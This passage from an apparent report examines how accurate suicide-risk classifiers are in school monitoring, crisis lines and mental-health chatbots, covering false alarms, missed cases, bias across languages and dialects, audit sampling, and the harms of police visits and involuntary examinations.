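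Misclassified text is a software error, which better software or different settings can make less common. An alert about a student who wrote about wanting to die isn't a software error, even if the student turns out to be safe, because staff would have had to ask the student to find that out, however good the software was. If staff mark such an alert as an error and the vendor retrains the classifier on their marks, it will learn not to flag plain statements of suicidal thoughts.

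When a school already knows about a student's risk and is managing it, the system could group repeated alerts about that student and send them to the counsellor who has the case. Switching off the alerts would be a mistake, because a student with a safety plan can still get worse, and a new message may be the first sign.

In Lawrence, the 200 or so homework alerts were probably misclassified text, at least where they concerned self-harm. The other nonissues, about 600, could have been any of the three. They may not all have been harmless writing, since most of the false positives from the SafeUT crisis line contained signs of suicidality when reviewers re-read them.

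### What reduces false alarms, and what it costs

The quickest way to reduce false alerts is to change the software's settings, as Lawrence did with Gaggle after the trouble with the photographs. A school can also remove a phrase from the list that triggers alerts. Natasha Torkzaban, a former Lawrence student, told the Associated Press that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Removing that phrase would have prevented the flag, but it would also have stopped Gaggle from flagging "I need to talk to someone about my mental health" if nothing else in the message matched.

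Exempting a device from monitoring stops its false alarms, but also any correct alerts. The Lawrence school district agreed to take Gaggle off about 160 devices used by journalism students, although the students allege in their lawsuit that the district never honoured the agreement.

**More context** helps with most of the causes above. The assignment's title can identify a text as an essay, and earlier messages can show that "kill me" is about homework. But harmless context can also lower the score of a real disclosure, as the line about the blood test did at the invented clinic. A student who learns that the system ignores anything headed "short story" can use that heading to avoid being flagged, much as Common Sense Media's tester presented a question about self-harm as a school project.

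**A second-stage model** rechecks whatever the first one flags. Suppose the first stage finds 90 of 100 true cases and raises 900 false alarms. If the second keeps 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false alarms, 81 true cases and 90 false alarms remain. PPV rises from 9% to 47%, but the number of missed cases rises from 10 to 19. The second stage can't recover cases the first one missed, so any true case it rejects adds to that number.

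Lawrence ran its old keyword filter alongside Gaggle for the first few weeks. The filter made 546,572 detections and Gaggle made 408. A district spokesperson told the Lawrence Journal-World that a large majority of the filter's detections were false because it could not determine context. The reduction must have saved a lot of work. But the district gave no count of real cases among the half a million detections that Gaggle did not make, so the reduction does not measure accuracy.

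**A different or retrained model** may reduce false alarms while missing only a few more crises, or it may miss many more. The next table is calculated from CRADLE Bench's published scores. The crises include abuse and sexual violence as well as suicide and self-harm. All the posts came from forums about crises, mental health or loneliness, so even the non-crisis posts are hard to classify.

| Model | Non-crisis posts flagged, of 186 | Crisis posts missed, of 414 |
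|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 110 |
| Majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 4 |

A buyer who looked only at false alarms would choose Qwen3-8B, which missed more than a quarter of the crises. The majority vote missed no more crises than Gemma and raised less than a third as many false alarms, so a stronger system can sometimes do better on both measures. However, running its three models costs more and takes longer. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, Claude and the vote, because a psychologist rechecked the labels of 131 posts on which the clinicians had disagreed with GPT and Claude, and could change them to match the models' answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

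Byun and colleagues also retrained some of the models on about 4,000 posts labelled by majority vote. Llama-3.3-70B then gave exactly the right set of labels for 78% of posts, up from 73%, but its average sensitivity across the categories fell by 3.4 percentage points, to 71%. The researchers think the retrained model had become less likely to assign a label, and that rare categories had too few training examples.

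With any of these changes, staff will notice the drop in false alarms within days, but newly missed cases won't appear in the alert log. Before adopting the new settings, a school can get a rough idea of what they would miss by running last term's correct alerts through them. If 6 of the 40 alerts that led to new action would have disappeared, the new settings would have missed at least those 6.

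## Why published accuracy does not carry over, and how to measure it locally

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the messages being classified as well as the software, so both can differ from the published figures when a service uses a classifier on its own users' messages. PPV can differ even if they don't, because the base rate is different. When a school reruns last term's alerts through new settings, it tests the software on its own students' writing rather than the writing used in a published evaluation.

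### The same classifier on another platform

Researchers usually train a classifier on part of a collection of texts and test it on the rest, which shows how well the classifier handles new texts from the same source. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), for example, lists F1 scores of up to 93% for suicidal ideation on Reddit data.

Testing a classifier on posts from a different source is a harder test. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four classifiers to sort posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal, then tested them on two other collections. The table leaves out one classifier that had already trained on the Reddit collection. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.

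| Test data | Average length | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts held back from the training collection | 118 words | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06 |
| Reddit comments | 14 words | 0.64–0.69 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Twitter posts | 19 words | 0.60–0.61 | 0.51–0.54 |

On Twitter, the classifiers ranked posts only slightly better than chance while remaining very confident.

The decline is probably larger than most services would see. The Reddit and Twitter collections were labelled for emotions, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness to "depression" and anger to "stress", so an angry comment about a football match would count as stress. Part of the decline therefore reflects a change in what the labels mean, and part may come from the much shorter texts. The BERT model that Song and colleagues trained to detect suicidal posts declined far less, from an F1 of 97.4% on Reddit posts to 93.9% on generated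 posts with indirect wording, though the second set had no harmless posts.

Pall and Yadav also tried two fixes, each using a small labelled sample from the new platform (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets). Rescaling the scores removed 88% of the calibration error but left the AUC almost unchanged. Retraining on the same sample raised the AUC by 0.22 on average, though some of that gain may have come from learning the new labels. Even so, a few hundred local examples can be worth collecting. If a service only rescales its scores, its classifier will still rank messages badly.

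Results can get worse even within one project. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a significant gap between results on its development data and on its final test data, and suggests that the two sets differed in makeup. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of suicidal ideation detectors, leaves tests on other populations, platforms and writing styles to future work.

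### Language, dialect and race

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* shows how badly an untuned model can do in a new setting. The researchers gave an Arabic-focused language model 60 transcribed calls to a Lebanese helpline, and it found none of the 18 high-risk calls. Its published scores match those of a program that answered "no" to every call, which would have been 70% accurate. The researchers counted any answer they could not parse as "no". After training on 237 calls from the same helpline, the model found 12 of the 18.

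A general-purpose model trained on English translations of the same calls found 16. This doesn't show that translation helps, because the gap is only four calls and the two models differ in more than language. The results also cover a narrow range of the helpline's calls, since the researchers used only those lasting five to ten minutes, and only 297 of 987 transcripts had a usable high-risk label.

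*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, all now old, on posts in several languages. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o had an F1 for suicidal ideation of 0.94 in Portuguese, 0.91 in Thai, 0.89 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. Ministral, a much smaller model, scored between 0.21 and 0.51. Each language had its own dataset and labelling method, so the Spanish posts may have been harder or less well labelled.

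The same study translated the posts into English and back, and reports that scores fell by different amounts in different languages. But its tables show that each model, when given step-by-step instructions, lost exactly the same number of points on all four suicidal ideation datasets: 7 for GPT-4o, 6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18 for Ministral. Separate measurements would rarely match like this, so these translation figures need repeating before anyone relies on them.

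Accuracy can vary between dialects of the same language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, on tweets in General American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). SpanEmo labelled 25% of the non-angry General American English tweets as angry, compared with 60% of the non-angry AAVE tweets. African American annotators fluent in AAVE supplied the reference labels for the AAVE tweets. The study did not test suicide detection, but a monitoring product that treats anger as a warning sign could make the same error. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that school software may flag historically marginalised students more often, and they found little research on whether these products work.

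A classifier may also miss more cases in some groups than in others. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) found that White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, but Black participants did not, according to HealthITAnalytics. A classifier that relies on such words could therefore miss more Black writers. The depression labels may also be inaccurate. Psychologist Ryan Boyd told Science News (*Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*) that standard depression questionnaires may not work well for some groups, such as Black men.

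The best-known racial comparison involving suicide is *Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race* (Rahman, Mozer and colleagues, 2022), which used case narratives from 37 US states. The researchers trained classifiers on known suicides and known homicides, then applied them to deaths of undetermined intent. A classifier trained on all races together predicted suicide in fewer than half of the undetermined cases. With race-specific training, the estimated suicide rate among Black people was comparable to the typical detection rate among White people, and the phrases that best predicted suicide differed by race. Rahman and colleagues conclude that official records contain an excess of misclassified Black suicides.

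The finding is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody knows the true cause of an undetermined death. A classifier that predicts more suicides may be finding hidden ones or making more mistakes. The training data also contained no accidental deaths, although an undetermined death could well have been an accident. In a 2026 conference abstract on the same death registry, Arseniev-Koehler reports preliminary hints of uneven classification by race and ethnicity, but not by sex. Investigators wrote these narratives after a death, so neither study measures how often a classifier misses a living person's message.

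There is even less evidence on age. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites work in which language models' detection of depression from speech varied with age, gender and language. This finding is a reason to check a classifier built for adults before using it on 13-year-olds, but it does not provide an error rate for suicide risk.

### A classifier from one German crisis line

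*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) describes a classifier built on data much closer to live use. The data came from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to 25, and the study covered users aged 14 and over. Three trained raters independently scored sessions on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview-based scale, then settled their disagreements by discussion. This gave much better labels than sorting posts by forum. The classifier chose between three categories, including "suicidal ideation" (a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts) and "advanced suicidal engagement" (a method, intent, preparation or an attempt).

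| Category | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 97% | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 71% | 65% |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 69% | 72% |

The classifier almost never mistook a suicidal session for a non-suicidal one. It was much less reliable at separating ideation from advanced engagement, which matters if a service uses it to decide who needs help first.

The validation design limits what another service can infer from the results. All 1,348 sessions came from one service over about five months. The researchers split them at random into 1,011 for training and 337 for testing, so both sets shared the same users, counsellors and period. They repeated the split five times, which shows how much the results vary by chance, but they did not test on later sessions or on another service.

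The researchers also excluded sessions that were too short to assess or ended early, but a live classifier would have to score them. They checked the 500 non-suicidal sessions by hand and replaced any that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. This makes the labels cleaner but may have removed some borderline cases.

Finally, the researchers copied sessions from the rarer categories until all three were the same size, in both the training set and the test set. The test set grew from 337 sessions to 420, with 140 in each category. If the classifier got a copied session wrong, the error counted more than once. Two-thirds of the test sessions were suicidal, so the PPVs apply to a mix of sessions that no service would have.

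A rough calculation shows the effect. The classifier correctly flagged about 101 of the 140 sessions with advanced engagement. A PPV of 69% implies about 45 false flags, nearly all of them ideation sessions, since it made almost no errors on non-suicidal ones. That means it misclassified about 32% of the ideation sessions as advanced. At the same rates, in a service with 1,000 sessions, 100 with ideation and 20 with advanced engagement, it would flag about 14 of the 20 correctly and 32 of the 100 wrongly, a PPV of 30%. The 32 people wrongly flagged would still be at risk, because they have suicidal thoughts, but the classifier would have overstated the severity.

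Thomas acknowledges several of these limits, including the small sample, a gender imbalance that may favour the way girls and young women write, and the need to recalibrate the scores before clinical use. Several authors work or worked for krisenchat. Self-reference was among the features that mattered most for suicidal ideation. It is the kind of marker that tracked depression in White but not Black Americans, and the study can't show whether self-reference would fail in the same way for other groups.

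### When the users or the software change

A local test also goes out of date. *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?* (2025) cites a study in which depression-detection models trained on one year's participants did worse on the next year's participants at the same institution. Those models used behavioural data from sensors. For models that analyse text, slang is another reason to expect accuracy to change, since each new school year brings students whose expressions may not appear in the training data.

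The software can change without any sign on a counsellor's screen. A vendor may replace the underlying language model, edit the instructions given to a language-model judge or move the threshold. The effect can be large. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT almost stopped naming hotlines in response to depression prompts after OpenAI launched its teen settings, a change it had announced. If a vendor makes a similar change without notice, a service will find out only by measuring.

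### Classifier, judge and chatbot in the Ash audit

Since an alert log contains no missed cases, a service must also read some unflagged text. *Beyond Simulations* offers a useful model, an audit of 20,000 real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash. Three pieces of software were involved:

- **The safety classifier** monitors what users write and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects risk.
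- **The chatbot** writes the replies and can give crisis resources itself, whether or not the classifier has detected anything.
- **The judge** is a separate language model that the researchers used afterwards to search the stored conversations. It had no part in the users' sessions.

The researchers drew 10,000 sessions at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They ran the judge four times on each session because its answer could vary. When the judge flagged a session that the classifier had not detected, two psychologists reviewed it for suicidal ideation or NSSI, and a third settled disagreements.

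| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as true cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The classifier missed at least 80 true cases, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The researchers counted the other three, which all concerned non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), as failures. In one, the user had only made an ambiguous reference to self-harm at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to agree to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, it calmed the user without offering resources.

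The fall from 45 to 35 does not mean that the classifier improved, because the researchers raised the judge's threshold in December. The lower threshold had produced more false positives than clinicians could keep reviewing. After the change, any December case that the judge flagged in only one or two runs went unreviewed.

*Beyond Simulations* reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 sessions that the judge flagged. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those. If all 456 sessions that the classifier detected were true cases, there were 536 true cases in total, and 3 of them (0.56%) went without crisis resources. Among the 80 cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed in 3, or nearly 4%.

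The classifier's sensitivity cannot be reliably calculated as 456 / (456 + 80), or 85%, because clinicians did not review the 456 sessions and some may have been false positives. The count also leaves out any cases that the judge missed, and two language models may overlook the same wording.

The researchers therefore added a check independent of both systems. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing what the classifier or judge had found. Six were true cases, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged these six and five others, which gives it a PPV of 54.5% (6 of 11) and a specificity of 99.2%. The published results for this sample don't include how many the classifier had detected.

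The sample still allows a rough estimate. If 1% of the 20,000 sessions were true cases, there were about 200, and a classifier that missed at least 80 of them would have a sensitivity of 60% or less. Six cases are too few to be sure, and the total could plausibly be as high as 430, in which case the sensitivity could be about 81%. Quoting the judge's 100% as though it described Ash's safety classifier is a serious mistake.

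The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from other users. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. The authors published the failures and explained the change of threshold, which counts in the audit's favour. But the transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot relabel them. A service that buys such a product should ask for an audit by people who have no stake in the result.

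### What six out of six can prove

The judge flagged all six true cases, but *Beyond Simulations* gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100% for its sensitivity. The lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a judge would have a 2.5% chance of flagging all six (0.541⁶ ≈ 0.025), because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. A judge with a true sensitivity of 80% would flag all six about a quarter of the time.

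The size of the interval depends on the number of true cases, not the number of sessions. Of the 600 sessions read, only six could test sensitivity. The PPV also rests on a small count. With 6 correct flags out of 11, the true value could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

If reviewers find no failures among n items, a shortcut called the rule of three lets them be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

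In the random sample of 600 conversations, every true case received crisis resources, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. This is a percentage of all conversations, not just those with a person at risk. In 20,000 conversations, it would allow for up to 100 failures, and there may have been only about 200 true cases. A failure rate "below 0.5%" could therefore mean that about half of the people at risk did not receive crisis resources.

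### How many unflagged messages to review

A service can use the rule of three in reverse to plan its own check. To rule out that the classifier misses more than a certain share of true cases, it needs to review roughly

n = 3 / (base rate × share missed)

unflagged messages and find no true cases among them. The formula is approximate, because it assumes that nearly all messages are unflagged.

| Base rate | To rule out missing more than half | To rule out missing more than 10% |
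|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 0.05% | 12,000 | 60,000 |

At 20 seconds a message, one reader would need about 17 hours to read 3,000 messages and more than 300 hours to read 60,000. A crisis line could read the 3,000 in a day or two. A chatbot company with a very low base rate could have the staff to read 60,000, but most schools could not.

Reviewers will often find missed cases, and the review is still useful when they do. With one missed case, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. Suppose a service screens 20,000 messages in a month, flags 200, and confirms 90 of the flags as true cases. Reviewers read 3,000 of the 19,800 unflagged messages and find two missed cases. That scales up to about 13 missed cases among all the unflagged messages, for an estimated sensitivity of 87%. The upper limit is 6.3/3,000 of the unflagged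 messages, or about 42 missed cases, so the sensitivity is probably at least 68%.

If reading 3,000 messages is too much, reviewers can concentrate on the messages most likely to contain missed cases. Suppose 500 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read half of them and find five true cases, each of which represents two. They also read one in 20 of the remaining unflagged messages and find one case, which represents 20. The estimate is therefore 10 + 20 = 30 missed cases, not the six they found. It is imprecise because 20 of the 30 come from a single case. But without the second sample, the service would have no information about true cases that the classifier scored far below the threshold.

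A language-model judge can narrow the search further. In the Ash audit, clinicians reviewed fewer than 1,000 sessions instead of 20,000. The random sample is still necessary because only it can reveal cases both systems missed.

How the service labels the messages matters as much as how many it reads. It should write down its definition of a true case first, then have two reviewers label each message independently. It should mix flagged and unflagged messages and hide the scores, so that the software doesn't influence the reviewers. The messages should be recent, because reviewers may find someone who needs help now. A member of staff has to be ready to respond if they do.

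### Comparing groups and repeating the check

A service that works with several groups will want to know whether the classifier's error rates differ between them. For missed cases, finding out may take years. Suppose a year of sampling finds 20 true cases written in English, of which the classifier flagged 18, and 5 in Spanish, of which it flagged 3. Sensitivity is 90% in English and 60% in Spanish, but the 95% confidence intervals are 68% to 99% and 15% to 95%, so the classifier may be much worse in Spanish or no worse at all.

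False alarm rates are easier to compare because harmless messages are plentiful. If the classifier flags 40 of 4,000 harmless English messages (1%) and 20 of 500 Spanish ones (4%), the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The service can act on it long before it has enough missed cases to compare.

Test messages can supplement real ones. *HALF* (2025), a framework for testing language models for bias, removes explicit clues about identity from a post and produces 18 versions that differ only in the stated gender, ethnicity and age group. If a classifier flags some versions and not others, the stated identity must be the reason. This method doesn't test dialect, because the rest of the wording stays the same. To test dialect, a service could ask fluent speakers to rewrite its test messages the way people they know would write them.

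A service can catch unannounced updates by running a fixed set of a few hundred labelled messages through the software every month. If the classifier flagged 90 of the 100 true cases in March and only 78 of the same cases in April, the software has changed, and the vendor should be able to explain how. But a fixed set can't show whether the people using the service now write differently. If its results stay the same while the number of flags per 1,000 live messages doubles, the live messages have probably changed. Staff then need a fresh sample to find out whether more people are at risk or the classifier is flagging more harmless text.

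## What missed cases and false alarms cost, and how a threshold is chosen

After a service measures how often its classifier makes errors, it still has to decide which kind of error it would rather make. Whether a lower threshold is an improvement depends on how much each kind harms the person who wrote the message, other people waiting for help, and the service.

### Delay and the queue

When a system misses a case, help usually comes late or not at all. At Cerebral, support staff also read patients' chats and had to pass every crisis to the specialists, so a message that CMD-1 missed could still reach the specialists later. In a school where nobody reads students' writing unless it is flagged, a missed message may never reach anyone. A parent who pays for monitoring and hears nothing may also be falsely reassured, though that harm is hard to document.

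False alarms also delay other people. Suppose a helpline has one counsellor, each conversation takes 20 minutes, and a suicidal texter is fourth in line. If the counsellor answers people in order of arrival, the texter waits an hour. If software moves flagged texters to the front and flags only her, she goes first. If it also flags the three people ahead of her by mistake, she still waits an hour. If it misses her and wrongly flags three people behind her, she waits two hours, twice as long as without the software.

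False alarms take up staff time, and staff who see too many may read later alerts less carefully. Larry Pruitt, a suicide prevention director in the US veterans' health system, said in Relias Media's *When Machine Learning Tools Are Used to Predict Suicide Risk* that prediction tools are likely to increase the number of patients classed as high-risk. Clinics then need enough staff to help them. He also warned that "suicide risk" is still a stigmatised label with real consequences for the person given it.

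### Families, trust and silence

A false alarm does the patient almost no harm if a specialist reads one message and closes the alert, but it can do much more harm if someone tells the family.

In *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 US parents within two weeks of an alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. About a third said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. About 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child, but a notable share said it had damaged the child's trust in them. Few had punished the child or called emergency services.

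These results are encouraging, but they come from parents, not children. More than half of the parents had themselves had suicidal thoughts, which may have made them more sympathetic than most. The survey also left out parents who felt no concern after reading the alert, so it can't show how a plain false alarm affects a family.

People who expect a harsh response may also stop disclosing, and there is good evidence that this happens with human listeners. Young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from professionals because they feared being reported or hospitalised. One student was not fully honest with a university counsellor because they didn't know what the counsellor would do. Girls in secure youth care in the Netherlands kept quiet for fear of the isolation room, according to *How do group workers respond to suicidal behavior*. These studies did not test monitoring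 software, but it is reasonable to expect students to be equally careful around it. If they are, false alarms will cause some later missed cases, because a student who has been questioned over a joke has a reason not to write about real suicidal thoughts.

### Police visits and involuntary care

There is very little research on what happens when software leads to a police visit. By 2018 Facebook's detection system had prompted 3,500 "wellness checks", but the company would not say how many were real emergencies, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Facebook said it did not track the outcomes, according to New Atlas. Crisis Text Line had sent police or other responders to users' homes more than 11,500 times by 2018, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018).

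A presentation published by the National Academies lists trauma, detention and a higher risk of suicide among the dangers of welfare checks. It also lists a lack of data on safety and outcomes, so these dangers are mostly feared rather than measured. In *Welfare checks for suicide risk management*, Wortzel, Barnes and colleagues found almost nothing in the medical literature on when clinicians should request a check, although they believe that a check done correctly could save a life.

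The evidence on involuntary hospitalisation is better, but it does not concern automated alerts. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom emergency doctors evaluated in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there hospitalise patients more readily than others, and patients are assigned to doctors almost at random. The study used this variation to estimate the effect of hospitalisation on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not. Hospitalisation raised these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also reduced their employment and earnings, which may partly explain the increase in deaths.

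deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that assignment is really random and that doctors affect outcomes only by hospitalising people. The second doubt is important. If the doctors who hospitalise more also treat patients differently in other ways, the method would attribute those effects to hospitalisation. The paper is also preliminary, and its estimate does not apply to patients whom any doctor would hospitalise. But someone who reaches an emergency department because of one ambiguous message is more likely to be a judgement call than a clear case, so services shouldn't assume that involuntary care is the safe choice.

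### Polk County's 72 examinations

The safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a school district of more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary examinations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Lurye reports that officers gave these figures at public school board meetings.

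About one alert in seven therefore ended in an examination. This does not mean that Gaggle saved 72 lives, because an examination is done to find out whether someone is in danger. Suicide is rare even among people in crisis, so most of these students would very probably have survived without being examined. For some, a counsellor and a parent might have protected them just as well.

It also doesn't mean that there were 72 errors. A student may have been in real danger at noon and calmer when a doctor saw him that evening. Even if the doctor found no danger, staff may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Some of the alerts may have concerned threats to other people, which the Baker Act also covers. The other 430 or so alerts are just as unclear, because some could have been set off by homework and others by suicidal students whom a counsellor helped without the police. To judge the programme,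 outsiders would need to know what the doctors found, how the students fared afterwards, and how similar students fared when staff responded in other ways.

The examination can begin with police taking a child to a psychiatric facility in handcuffs, sometimes over the parents' objections, according to *D.P., et. al. v. School Board of Palm Beach County, et al* from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights group that has campaigned against the practice. The SPLC counts at least 1,216 examinations started by the Palm Beach County district between the 2016 and 2020 school years, 252 of them on elementary school students. The district agreed to settle the families' lawsuit in 2023. One boy with a disability left his elementary school in handcuffs after eating pieces of paper and swinging his arms in the office, according to Stet News' *Five children* (2023). Software did not prompt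 his examination, as far as the account shows, but a false alarm that leads to an examination can do the same harm.

In August 2023, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made in a chat with classmates. The alert was for a perceived threat of violence, not self-harm, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended. But a Tennessee law passed that year requires anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it immediately to law enforcement. Under such a rule, a false alarm can do serious harm however good the classifier is, because staff have little room to ask questions first.

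### The cost rule

Once a service has decided how bad each error is, simple arithmetic gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that a message is a true case. C_FP is the cost of acting on a message that isn't one, and C_FN is the cost of not acting on one that is. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

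which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the service should act when p, the probability of a true case, is above 50%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, it should act when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. For example, suppose 100 messages each have a 10% chance of being a true case. Acting on all of them causes about 90 false alarms, while ignoring them misses about 10 cases, which is as bad as 200 false alarms.

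The rule works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated and each extra false alarm does the same amount of harm. The second condition fails once staff are too busy to answer everyone.

### How CMD-1's designers chose 20 to 1

Swaminathan and colleagues applied this rule to CMD-1, which they tested live in 2022 and described in 2023. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms each would be willing to review to avoid one missed crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20. A false alarm here wasted some of a crisis specialist's time, so the ratio is little guide to how a patient would weigh a false alarm that led to a call to her family.

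The researchers trained the model on 721 messages and tested it on another 481 from the same period. They then retrained it on all 1,202 and ran it for a month on Cerebral's incoming messages.

| | Earlier messages | Live messages, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored | 481 | 9,795 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97.0% |
| PPV | 35% | 66% |

In the first test, CMD-1 flagged 88% of the harmless messages. Its PPV of 35% was barely better than the 33% it would have had by flagging everything. The live results were far better, with a daily PPV between 48% and 85%, but they cover only those of the 102,471 patient messages that had passed the keyword list.

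By these figures, CMD-1 correctly flagged about 516 crises that month and raised roughly 270 false alarms. The researchers counted 17 missed crises, 4 of which the keyword list had excluded. The designers weighted one miss as heavily as 20 false alarms. By that measure, the 17 misses equaled 340 false alarms, so they were still the larger problem.

The true number of misses may be higher. Staff recorded a missed crisis only if they came across it during their normal work, and the researchers assumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. Another table in the paper lists 28 crises excluded by the keyword list, not 4. If 28 is right, the whole system missed 41 crises and its sensitivity was about 93%.

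The threshold is also uncertain. For a calibrated model, the 20-to-1 ratio implies a threshold of 0.048. But the researchers searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost, and their results tables give 0.01, which would imply a ratio of 99 to 1 if the model were calibrated. The published scores don't fit either threshold. Half of the harmless live messages scored above 0.019, so a threshold of 0.01 should have flagged more than half of them, not 3%. Another service could use the same method but should calculate its own threshold.

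Response times fell from more than nine hours on average to a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very long waits can raise an average much more than a median. The earlier figure also covers chat messages generally, while the later one covers only flagged messages. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall. Most of the remaining delay came before the alert appeared, since the software checked for new messages every ten minutes. Specialists typically reviewed an alert within about a minute. The study did not measure whether patients fared better as a result.

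CMD-1 uses logistic regression, which is now old technology. Swaminathan and colleagues suggested that large language models might improve CMD-1's PPV, and newer detectors such as Verily's use them. The cost rule applies to both kinds of classifier.

### Matching the threshold to the response

CMD-1 could use a low threshold because the response was mild. The table below applies the cost rule to other responses to a flag for suicidal thoughts. The cost of a missed case is what the person loses by not getting that response. All the costs are invented except the 20 for CMD-1.

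| Response to a flag | Cost of a missed case (false alarm = 1) | PPV needed | PPV needed if a missed case costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show hotline numbers | 200 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Move the message up a specialist's queue | 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Have a counsellor ask the person privately | 10 | 9% | 4.8% |
| Tell a parent | 3 | 25% | 14% |
| Send police | 0.25 | 80% | 67% |
| Start an involuntary examination | 0.05 | 95% | 91% |

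These are the lowest PPVs at which acting on a group of flags does more good than harm. The messages that score just above a threshold should meet this standard as a group, not only all flags on average. CMD-1's average PPV of 66% was far above 4.8% because many of the messages it flagged were very likely to be crises.

The harm of failing to send police is set at only 0.25, even though the person could die, because it is an average over everyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. Most of them are not about to act, and a counsellor could call them instead. Suppose that for 1 in 1,000 of these people, a police visit tonight would prevent an attempt that a call would not. If the service counts an attempt as 1,250 times as bad as an unwanted visit, each visit to a true case prevents 1.25 units of harm on average. The visit also causes 1 unit of harm, because police at the door can frighten a suicidal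 person too, so the net benefit is 0.25.

If the service counts an attempt as no more harmful than 1,000 visits, sending police to everyone flagged has no net benefit, even if the classifier is never wrong about suicidal thoughts. But when someone writes that they are about to act and nobody can reach them, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is far too low. At 1 in 10, each visit prevents 125 units of harm, and the required PPV falls below 1%.

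Staff therefore need to know how immediate the danger is and whether anyone can reach the person, which a general "suicide risk" flag doesn't show. A service can find out by starting with a milder response. A specialist reads the message, a counsellor writes back, and the person's answers show whether a stronger response is justified. Crisis Text Line decides when to call emergency services in roughly this way. But this works only if someone is available to start it. A principal who gets an alert at home at night may have to choose between calling the police and waiting until morning.

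### A published requirement

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate suicide prediction must be to justify its cost. They modelled a system that uses US patients' medical records to decide who should be offered help, and counted it as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

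| Help offered | Health care cost per patient | Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | PPV needed to predict attempts |
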